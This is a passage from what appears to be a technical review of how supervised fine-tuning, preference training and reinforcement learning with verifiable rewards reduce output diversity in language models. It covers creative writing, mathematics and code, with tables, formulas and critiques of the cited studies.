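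| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The −38 for Instruct is measured from the base model, but diversity rose during Instruct's own supervised stage. That stage started from the Think model, which supervised fine-tuning had left with only 38% of the base model's diversity, and raised the figure to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the broader data, but note that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own.

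DPO's effect also depended on the training that came before it. It removed 37% of Instruct's remaining diversity but only about 10% of Think's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model's answers are nearly all alike, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what it already writes, which leaves DPO little to change.

RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence than it seems that rewards alone do little harm, because the reward barely changed the model's performance on a set of school mathematics problems. RL-Zero's variants solved 50% to 61% of the problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Diversity could be expected to survive such a small change. A reward step that improved RL-Zero as much as Think's training improved Think might have reduced diversity more.

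The final models used varied words to say much the same thing. The average distance in meaning between answers fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, while length-corrected Distinct-n, which measures variety of wording, stayed stable or rose. Think lost the most diversity on value-laden conversations (78%) and on questions that invite common misconceptions (79%). On the misconception questions, taking the majority answer among 16 samples made every model less accurate, because the samples shared the misconception.

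### Setting the wrong answers aside

Some lost variety is welcome. A base model that gets half its sums wrong produces more varied answers than one that gets them right. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured the diversity of all outputs, D_a, and of the correct ones alone, D_c. The share of the loss that is real narrowing is then

$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}}-D_c^{\text{final}}}{D_a^{\text{base}}-D_a^{\text{final}}}$$

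If overall diversity falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and diversity among correct answers falls from 0.20 to 0.10, half of the loss is real narrowing and half is the removal of errors. Real narrowing accounted for 83% of the loss on instructions with checkable formats, 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of coding problems and under 10% on another. However, the correct programs in that last set were rather uniform in structure according to measures designed for code.

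*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) also sets a quality threshold but reports a contrary result. Preference-tuned models, especially those trained with reinforcement learning, had less variety in vocabulary and syntax but, according to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, more diversity among high-quality outputs.

Both results can be true. Suppose a base model gives four acceptable answers out of 16, all different, and an assistant gives 15 acceptable answers of only six kinds. The assistant offers more usable variety, although its acceptable answers are more alike on average. D_c is an average distance, so having more correct answers does not in itself raise it. Someone who wants several good ideas from one request may prefer the assistant, but the narrowing is still a concern for anyone who wants the answers to represent a range of opinion, even if the answers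 are good.

### Which comparisons isolate the reward step

Several of the comparisons that people cite in this dispute change more than one thing at a time.

| Comparison | What differs | Isolates the reward step? |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 | Training method, and possibly data that OpenAI did not disclose | No |
| Base and aligned models in Yang and colleagues | Every step after base training | No |
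| Supervised and RLHF summarisers in Kirk and colleagues | The reward step | Yes |
| Best-of-16 and RLHF summarisers in the same study | How the system uses one reward model | No, it tests selection against training |
| Olmo 3 before and after DPO | The preference step | Yes, for DPO |
| Olmo 3 base model and RL-Zero | The reward step | Yes, but with little gain in quality |
| Olmo 3 Think and Instruct | Supervised data, preference data and starting model | No |

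The RLHF summarisers and the DPO stage of Instruct show that optimising for preferences can reduce the diversity of a model whose output is still varied. But the largest single loss of diversity in Olmo 3 came before any reward training, when Think was trained to imitate two other models. That loss is still partly connected to rewards, because at least one of those models, DeepSeek-R1, had undergone reward training.

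### Narrow examples

Next-word training teaches a model to match the distribution of its data, so narrow data should produce a narrow model. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* attributes the collapse to supervised fine-tuning on a narrow range of examples, and reports that larger models lose more variety. Its proposed alternative produced one-sixth as much collapse. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* found that reasoning models' pass@k fell during supervised fine-tuning and did not recover during later reward training.

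If the examples are the problem, better examples should fix it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) tested this with the "collision gap", the chance that two of the model's outputs coincide minus the same chance for the population it should represent:

$$\sum_x\pi(x)^2-\sum_x p(x)^2$$

Two rolls of a fair die give the same number with probability 0.17. When a reader of the 2022 post asked text-davinci-002 to roll a die, the model gave six a probability of more than 73%, so two of its rolls would give the same number with probability 0.53 or more, a gap of at least 0.37. In the 2026 experiments, fine-tuning on more data from the target population brought the gap closer to zero. This suggests that the gap comes from too little data rather than an inherent flaw in fine-tuning, at least where developers can collect enough examples from the population they want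 to match.

### The chat format

A chat system wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) argue that these markers themselves make answers to open-ended requests more alike. They found the effect in tasks such as story completion, even at high sampling temperatures.

The 2022 post contains a similar observation. When the prompt imitated a session with a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 produced random numbers more evenly than davinci did. Much of that improvement disappeared when the same code appeared inside a chat. The model could therefore still produce variety in some settings. The format is only partly an alternative to the other explanations, because a marker has no effect until training has taught the model how to write after it.

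Karouzos and colleagues tested a different part of the format by inserting an empty reasoning block, which made the Think models answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell by as much as 32%, but diversity did not recover. The empty block presumably left the chat markers in place, so the result does not contradict Yun and colleagues.

### Slight preferences and strong optimisation

Human raters may simply like familiar answers. Even a weak preference of this kind can have a large effect. If raters choose answer A over answer B with probability p, a reward model that fits their choices gives A a reward that is ln(p/(1−p)) higher. By the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, training then multiplies the ratio of A to B by

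$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 0.05, the weight Kirk and colleagues used, a preference of 52.5% multiplies the ratio by about 7, and a preference of 60% multiplies it by about 3,300. With β = 1, the 60% preference would multiply it by only 1.5. A slight preference among raters can thus become nearly universal in the model's answers, but it takes both the preference and the optimisation to cause this. These figures describe the optimum, however, and the runs with different KL weights suggest that real training can end far from it.

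*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the optimisation itself, as Korbak and colleagues did. This would help explain why collapse persists despite careful tuning. The usual reward also scores each answer separately, so a joke gets the same score no matter how often the model has told it.

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty to RLHF. On Reddit summaries, output diversity was 16.7% higher than with ordinary RLHF for a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model and 6.2% higher for a 7-billion-parameter version. On general instructions, the new method produced more varied wording than the supervised model, so a reward step need not reduce variety of wording. But Olmo 3's answers converged in meaning while their wording stayed varied, and *Rethinking Post-training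 Diversity Collapse* found that stories still became more alike in their openings and emotional arcs under training methods designed to preserve diversity.

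## 2018–2026: story generation and other creative writing

A request for a story has many good answers, so users miss out on the others when a model keeps giving the same one. *Controllable Neural Story Plot Generation via Reward Shaping* (Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2018) describes an early attempt to train a story generator on a reward. It is one of the seven papers that Korbak and colleagues cite as evidence of degeneration, but the evidence it provides is weak. Much better studies of fiction and poetry have appeared since 2025.

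### Plots that had to end in love or marriage

The 2018 system produced plots as sequences of events rather than sentences. Each event had a subject, a verb, an object and one further noun, with broad categories in place of the actual words. The researchers first trained a network to predict the next event in film plots that resembled soap operas. They then used REINFORCE to steer its plots towards a chosen final verb, either "admire" (which covers falling in love) or "marry".

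A reward given only at the end would have been too rare to learn from, so the model received a reward for the verb in each event. The reward was higher for verbs that tended to occur shortly before the goal, a wedding, in the training plots. To stop the model from jumping straight to the goal, the researchers grouped the verbs by reward, and during training the restricted version of the model could follow a verb only with one from the next group up.

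| Model | Reached "admire" | Reached "marry" | Perplexity (admire / marry) | Events per plot (admire / marry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-event prediction | 35.5% | 39.9% | 48.06 / 48.06 | 7.11 / 6.94 |
| Reward, unrestricted verbs | 15.8% | 24.1% | 5.73 / 9.78 | 7.32 / 7.38 |
| Reward, restricted verbs | 94.3% | 93.4% | 7.61 / 7.05 | 4.90 / 5.76 |

On average, the restricted model reached the goal in about 94% of plots, compared with 38% for the baseline. The fall in perplexity probably isn't a sign of repetitive text, because perplexity was measured on held-out text and should have risen if the model had collapsed onto one way of reaching the goal. Tambwekar and colleagues count the fall as an improvement. It is unclear how much of the fall came from the reward, because the reward-trained models had 200 more rounds of training than the baseline.

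The system stopped generating as soon as the goal verb appeared, so a model that reaches the goal more often will tend to write shorter plots. The shorter plots are therefore not clear evidence of damage either.

For the human study, pairs of trained volunteers turned five plots from the restricted model, five from the baseline and three from the original films into plain English. Then 150 participants rated the restricted model's plots significantly higher than the baseline's for having a plausible order and for following a single plot. The researchers report no significant degradation on any other question.

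That study could not have detected poor language, because people wrote the sentences. It was also a poor test for repetition, because translators can vary the wording of similar events. The researchers treat the questions about grammar, repetition and interesting language as irrelevant to the model. They chose only plots of 5 to 10 events, which excluded the shortest ones. Five plots are also too few to show whether a model keeps telling the same story. The paper therefore contains no evidence of a loss of variety, though it doesn't rule one out.

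### Fiction at four stages of training

The best before-and-after evidence on fiction comes from Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*. They took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 that recruited writers wrote in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a free self-publishing site. They cut each story at four points and had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model each write five continuations from each cut. The versions were the base model and the models produced by supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then training on rewards from automatic checks.

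One measure is how unevenly a story moves between topics. The researchers represented each sentence as a vector, measured the distance between neighbouring sentences, and divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. A story that lingers on one subject and then switches abruptly to another scores high. The other measures in the table use a network that represents writing style and largely ignores content. All the figures are for the *New Yorker* stories.

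| Text | Unevenness of topic jumps | Style variance across stories (human = 1) | Style variance among continuations of one opening (base = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.105 | 1 | – |
| Base model | 0.096 | 6.03 | 1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.089 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| After DPO | 0.081 | 0.49 | 0.37–0.43 |
| After automatic rewards | 0.081 | 0.52 | 0.37–0.43 |

The last column shows per-input diversity. Supervised fine-tuning removed about a sixth of it, and DPO then removed about half of what was left. Training with automatic rewards for checkable answers made almost no further difference, presumably because those rewards put little pressure on how the model wrote fiction. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the narrowing as growing with every stage.

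The drop from 6.03 to 0.84 is harder to interpret. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the later versions received an instruction in chat format, so the difference in prompts may explain part of the drop. The base model's style also varied six times as much as that of the human writers, so its variance is not a good target. However, DPO reduced the variance to well below the human level.

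Emotion changed in a similar way. A classifier labelled conflict as the main emotion in about 20% of human sentences, 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the final model's. It classed 29%, 13% and 45% as neutral, respectively. The paper claims that the final model was farther from human writing on these measures than the base model. Its percentages contradict this. The final model's share of conflict is about 12 points from the human share, compared with 27 for the base model, and both models are 16 points from the human share of neutral sentences.

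The error matters because the claim is one of two arguments against a more favourable interpretation, that training only tones down an overwrought base model as an editor would. Three other model families also fit this interpretation on this measure. The combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity in their continuations fell from 55–68% to 33–39%, closer to the human figure of 41%. The style results are harder to explain as good editing, because training moved the model's style away from that of *The New Yorker*, which is professionally edited.

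Diversity across inputs fell too. The three human collections differed by up to 17.8 percentage points in their share of emotionally charged sentences, but the final model's continuations of them differed by only 3.3. The largest difference in style between collections fell from 0.61 to 0.01 on the paper's scale. The model therefore wrote in much the same way whether the opening came from a literary magazine or a self-publishing site. No readers took part, so the study does not show whether people would notice or mind the loss of diversity.

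### Original poems and pleasant poems

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked readers to judge four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. Three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 wrote the poems: the base model, Meta's own assistant, and Tulu, an assistant that another group built from the same base model. Each model wrote five poems per topic. Readers compared pairs of poems on the same topic, with separate comparisons for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. They made 720 comparisons in all, and the table shows how often each model wrote the winning poem.

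| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's assistant | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the three models were equally original, the base model would win all four originality contests about once in 81 tries. But a contest rewards the best of five poems, and a model whose poems vary a lot in quality has a better chance of producing one outstanding poem. The result therefore reflects peak originality and does not directly measure how much each model's poems differ from one another.

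The contests do not isolate the reward step, since both assistants had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. A hide-and-seek game in the same paper does separate the stages. The model chose a hiding place, and an opponent that knew its probabilities searched the likeliest one. A perfectly random player would have a net score of 71.4, which is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 51.0. Tulu scored 6.2 after supervised fine-tuning, −30.2 after DPO and −33.6 after its final reward stage. Here too, the first two stages did nearly all the narrowing. (Predictability is a real handicap in this game, which is not always true in writing.)

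### Lighthouse keepers and rivers of time

Other studies, which have no base models for comparison, show only that finished assistants write alike.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from small current models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. They gave each model five versions of the request "write a story", 1,000 times each. At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. About half of the stories contained "lighthouse", and 56% of Claude's stories had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". More than a quarter of all the stories contained the name Elias, which was about 900 times as common in them as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

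The Allen Institute publishes its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. Of 78,958 stories in the post-training data, about 3,000 contained one of the 11 words. The words appeared in 3.0% of the stories for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those for DPO and 10.9% of those for reward training. This suggests that preference data contributed, but the evidence is only a correlation. For the preference pairs, they counted only the accepted story, so the figures do not show whether stories with these words were accepted more often than rejected.

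The jump from under 4% to 88.3% also does not measure how strongly training amplified the pattern. Much of the training fiction was fan fiction about existing characters, and there is no particular reason to expect a model to write that when the user asks only for "a story".

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of requests in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations with chatbots and sampled 50 answers to each prompt from each of 25 models. They measured similarity by comparing vector representations of the answers, with a score of 1 meaning that the vectors point in the same direction. For 79% of the combinations of model and prompt, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for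 a social media page.

These numbers are far above the 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers, partly because most of those random pairs answered different prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

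The best-known example in the *Artificial Hivemind* paper is a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the paper as saying that the answers formed "just two primary clusters", time as a river and time as a weaver. Another version of the text refers only to two prominent regions in a two-dimensional plot. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and had a language model label the metaphors. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%. Less common metaphors included sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers. In the *Artificial Hivemind* data, rivers accounted for 90.2% and weaving for 3.3%.

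The description of two clusters was wrong, but the answers did concentrate on a few metaphors. Among answers that offered a single metaphor, the effective number of different metaphors was only 1.86. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. Neither study collected answers from people, who might well mention rivers too.

*Echoes in AI* (2025) shows why measuring diversity in stories requires comparing plots as well as words. GPT-4 continued a short story by Franz Kafka 100 times, and the continuations repeated both plot elements and words such as "bakery".

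### Do raters prefer the familiar?

Zhang and colleagues (2025), who proposed a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling, attribute the loss of diversity to the people who rate the answers. They argue that raters systematically prefer text that feels typical, and that training on their choices passes this preference on to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the preference typicality bias and classes the resulting collapse as a problem in the data rather than purely in the algorithm.

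The poetry contests give this explanation modest support. Preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. The second figure is so close to zero that it suggests indifference to originality more than dislike of it, and a pleasant poem is not necessarily a familiar one. Elias the lighthouse keeper is harder to explain this way, because he is rare in published fiction and raters are unlikely to have favoured him because they knew him from books. They might still have liked the cosy, old-fashioned settings around him.

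Verbalized Sampling is meant to restore variety without retraining the model. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model that has lost variety may usually give the same joke when asked for one, but its most likely response to a request for five should be a list of five different jokes.

An independent comparison suggests that most of the benefit comes from requesting several answers, not from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested Verbalized Sampling on simple questions with many possible answers and measured what share of these the model covered in up to 100 attempts. With GPT-4o, a plain request for many answers covered 92.8%, and adding probabilities lowered this to 87.2%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding probabilities raised coverage from 92.4%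 to 93.8%. The original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered less, at 77.6% with GPT-4o and 89.3% with Llama. These were not creative tasks, so the method may do better on stories. But even a large improvement on stories would show only that the model could still produce other answers, not that raters caused the narrowing.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting made responses more diverse, and they use this to dispute the case for changing how models are trained. But prompting leaves users to elicit the diversity themselves, which is why Jiang and colleagues want models that give varied responses by default.

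### Giving unusual stories more weight

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, changed the preference training itself. Their data came from a Reddit forum where many people write stories for the same prompt and readers vote on them. Ordinary DPO learns from pairs of stories, one with more votes than the other. The modified version multiplies each pair's loss by a weight δ that depends on how unusual the winning story is:

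$$L=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\delta_w\,\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

Here y_w is the winner, y_l is the loser and π₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The weight starts as the winner's average distance, in meaning or style, from the other stories for its prompt. The researchers then rescale the weights so that the lowest is 0 and they add up to the number of stories. If four stories have average distances of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, subtracting the minimum and scaling the rest gives weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3. The model therefore learns most when the most unusual story wins and nothing when either of the two most typical stories wins.

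Chung and colleagues trained their models on 421,330 stories and tested them on 1,000 prompts, generating four stories for each. They scored quality with a model that predicts Reddit votes. Their best model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, wrote stories that were almost as varied in meaning as the human ones and slightly less varied in style. Its quality score was slightly below GPT-4o's. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, diversity rose by 23% and the quality score fell by 5%.

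That quality score is a rough guide, since stories by GPT-4o and other commercial assistants also scored higher than the human ones. The researchers therefore compared sets of four stories by hand, using summaries.

| Comparison | Which set had the best story? | Which set was more varied? |
|---|---|---|
| Modified DPO against GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| Modified DPO against ordinary DPO | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

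The comparison with GPT-4o does little to show the effect of the new weights, because the two models differ in nearly everything. Even Chung and colleagues' models without the new weights, trained on the same Reddit stories, were more varied than GPT-4o. The second row isolates the effect of the weights. The gain in variety there was significant and the difference in quality was not, but the judges were five of the paper's own authors. They did not know which model had written which set. Their agreement on variety in this comparison was only 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

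When there were at most four stories per prompt, a larger share of winners had a weight of zero, and the quality score dropped further. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 brought the score back to the level of ordinary DPO but lost part of the gain in variety. DivPO, which selects unusual winners and typical losers for training, usually had slightly higher quality scores than the researchers' method but less variety.

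These results all come from training on a fixed set of human stories. Pilot runs with PPO, which would have trained the model on its own stories, did not work on this data. Chung and colleagues' automatic diversity scores also compared vectors, and such scores can miss the convergence in openings and emotional arcs that *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reported.

More recent methods put variety into the reward for the model's own samples. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* generates a group of answers to each prompt and builds a table of their similarities. It measures variety by the table's determinant, a number that shrinks as the answers become more alike. For two answers with similarity s,

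$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1&s\\s&1\end{pmatrix}=1-s^2$$

For two answers, the determinant is 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5, 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9, and 0 if they are identical, so repetition lowers the reward. But in a larger group, a single exact duplicate makes the determinant zero, so the measure needs some correction to distinguish one repeat from many.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trains its system, DIVLM, in two stages. The first continues next-word training on creative writing chosen for variety of style and narrative, and the second uses reinforcement learning to make the system's stories more diverse. The paper's reason for this order is that reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do, a limit that also appeared in the translation experiments.

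## 2025–2026: reasoning and code models trained on checkable answers

When a program can check an answer, training does not need a model of human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward of 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer, or if code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the program checks only the result. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) brought the method to wide attention.

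Such a check is rarely wrong about whether an answer is correct, so it avoids most of the errors of learned reward models. But every correct answer gets the same reward, however often the model has already produced that solution and however garbled its reasoning is.

### From a group of answers to an update

GRPO, the algorithm behind the recent translation systems, is also commonly used to train reasoning and code models. Suppose it samples eight answers to a problem and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

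Training of this kind can make a model more accurate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. In this invented example, a test has two problems, A and B:

| | Chance of solving A in one attempt | Chance of solving B in one attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.997 |
| After training | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.613 |

Before training, 85% of groups of eight answers to B contain no correct answer, so training rarely reinforces a correct solution to B. But updates on A change the same parameters and can make B's rare correct solution even less likely.

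*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* found that as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model settled on answers to the problems they had solved, they also gave fewer different answers to the problems they had not solved. Over a whole training run, they eventually solved fewer training problems than the base model did with the same number of samples.

### Mathematics: better at one attempt, worse at hundreds

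Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. They had no supervised stage between the base model and reward training, so the comparison isolates the effect of reward training. On six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did better when allowed one or a few attempts at each problem. The base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

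Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set. The figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
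| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On the Omni-MATH test, most of the gain in pass@1 came before most of the loss in pass@256. The first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4.

The same paper compares six training algorithms, probably all early in training, since its GRPO figures come from the 150-step model. Three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test, and all six exceeded it on MATH500. RLVR therefore does not always lower pass@k at large k, at least not at first.

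Part of the rise in pass@1 on MATH500, from 34.5% to 74.4%, may come from learning to present answers properly, which would be a gain in fluency. The base models had no worked examples in their prompts and often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical replies.

A model given hundreds of attempts may get the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore do not explain the base model's advantage. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

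Sampling at a higher temperature did not restore what the model had lost, much as with the CIDEr-trained captioning models. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its pass@k slightly but left it below the base model's.

They conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but does not teach it new ones. Part of their evidence is that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's reasoning, but they tested this on only two problems.

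### Programming

For code, Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that another group had trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems. On three benchmarks, including 279 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, the trained model again outperformed the model it started from when given few attempts but fell behind it when both were given many. DeepCoder-14B, a stronger code model, showed the same pattern on LiveCodeBench.

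Guessing is less of a concern here, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance. For about 50 of the LiveCodeBench problems, the paper lists which ones each model solved. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 before reward training and 20 afterwards, losing four and gaining one. Both models had supervised training before the reward step, so the comparison does not show how they differ from their base models.

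### How fast entropy falls

A loss of entropy accompanies these changes. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models from four families, using three algorithms and no KL penalty. During the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. Entropy then continued to fall towards zero. The researchers fitted the relation between entropy H and performance R with

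$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where a and b are constants. At zero entropy, the formula gives R = b − a, so it predicts a ceiling that the model reaches when it has no entropy left to lose.

When H is small, eᴴ is nearly a straight line, so the gain in performance is roughly proportional to the loss of entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured an entropy of 0.3657 in its own model before training. If this is in nats, the formula says that a model starting there would have made

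$$\frac{e^{0.366}-e^{0.099}}{e^{0.366}-1}=0.76$$

of its possible gain once its entropy had fallen by 73%. The exact match with the reported 76% is partly luck, because the models differ, but it shows that the two percentages are consistent with the formula.

The relation is a correlation from runs that did nothing to control entropy, so it does not show that a model must lose entropy to become more accurate. Low entropy could still slow learning. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that the size of the gradient is at most twice the entropy, so a model with almost no entropy can barely learn from its reward.

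An update generally lowers entropy when it reinforces tokens that are already likely, and raises it when it reinforces unlikely ones. The usual safeguard against large updates in PPO and GRPO can favour likely tokens, because it stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by more than a set proportion, often 20%, since the sample was drawn. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then reach only about 0.012, while one at 0.8 can reach 0.96.

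*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the two limits separately on mathematics problems. Removing the upper limit raised entropy, while removing the lower limit, which restricts how far a token's probability can fall, reduced it.

### Longer training and the disputed ceiling

In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA disputed the idea that the starting model sets a fixed limit on what the trained model can solve. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model had failed in every sampled attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks, pass@128 stayed level or fell, consistent with the findings of Yue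 and colleagues.

The two studies trained their models differently. The NVIDIA model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning before the reward training began. The researchers also used a KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so the penalty did not tie the model to its starting point. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run started from a base model, trained on one kind of problem and used no KL penalty. Neither study shows which of these differences mattered most.

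Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that falling pass@k does not prove that a model has learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p changes pass@k at the rate

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\Big[1-(1-p)^k\Big]=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

The rate at which pass@256 rises with p, the probability that a single sample is correct, is 198 when p is 0.001 but practically zero when p is 1/8. One correct answer in a group of eight gives an estimated p of 1/8. Further training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already prefers. The researchers call this overtraining.

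One study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training set, sampling eight answers per problem. The share of training devoted to problems where at least seven of the eight answers were correct rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. On two harder benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The claim that one success is enough is slightly overstated. If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.01 per sample, it has an 8% chance of producing a correct answer in a group of eight, but its pass@256 on that problem is 0.92 and can still improve.

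Chen and colleagues also followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. A model with a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems. A stronger result came from training only on problems with no correct answer in the group, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They gave wrong answers a reward of −1, which may have let the model learn from groups that GRPO would ignore.

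The proposed method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, directs training towards problems where it can still improve pass@k, and the reported average pass@k is higher across a wide range of k. This is evidence against a fixed ceiling, although ordinary RLVR can still leave a model able to solve fewer problems than before.

### Counting different correct solutions

Pass@k measures whether a model finds any solution, not how many different ones it finds. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark called ModeBench to measure the second. Every problem has several correct solutions, and a program identifies which one the model has found. The five types of problem include colouring a graph, solving an algebra problem and writing Python code. If q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c, diversity is

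$$1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

This measure is the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers use different solutions. An even split between two solutions gives 0.5, and a 90–10 split gives 0.18. Because the measure ignores wrong answers, a model cannot raise it by making varied mistakes or lower it through greater accuracy alone.

The researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each type of problem with each of three RLVR algorithms. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The largest loss was in Python, where the model solved 73 of 128 unseen problems in more than one way before training. After training with one variant of GRPO, it solved only 22 in more than one way.

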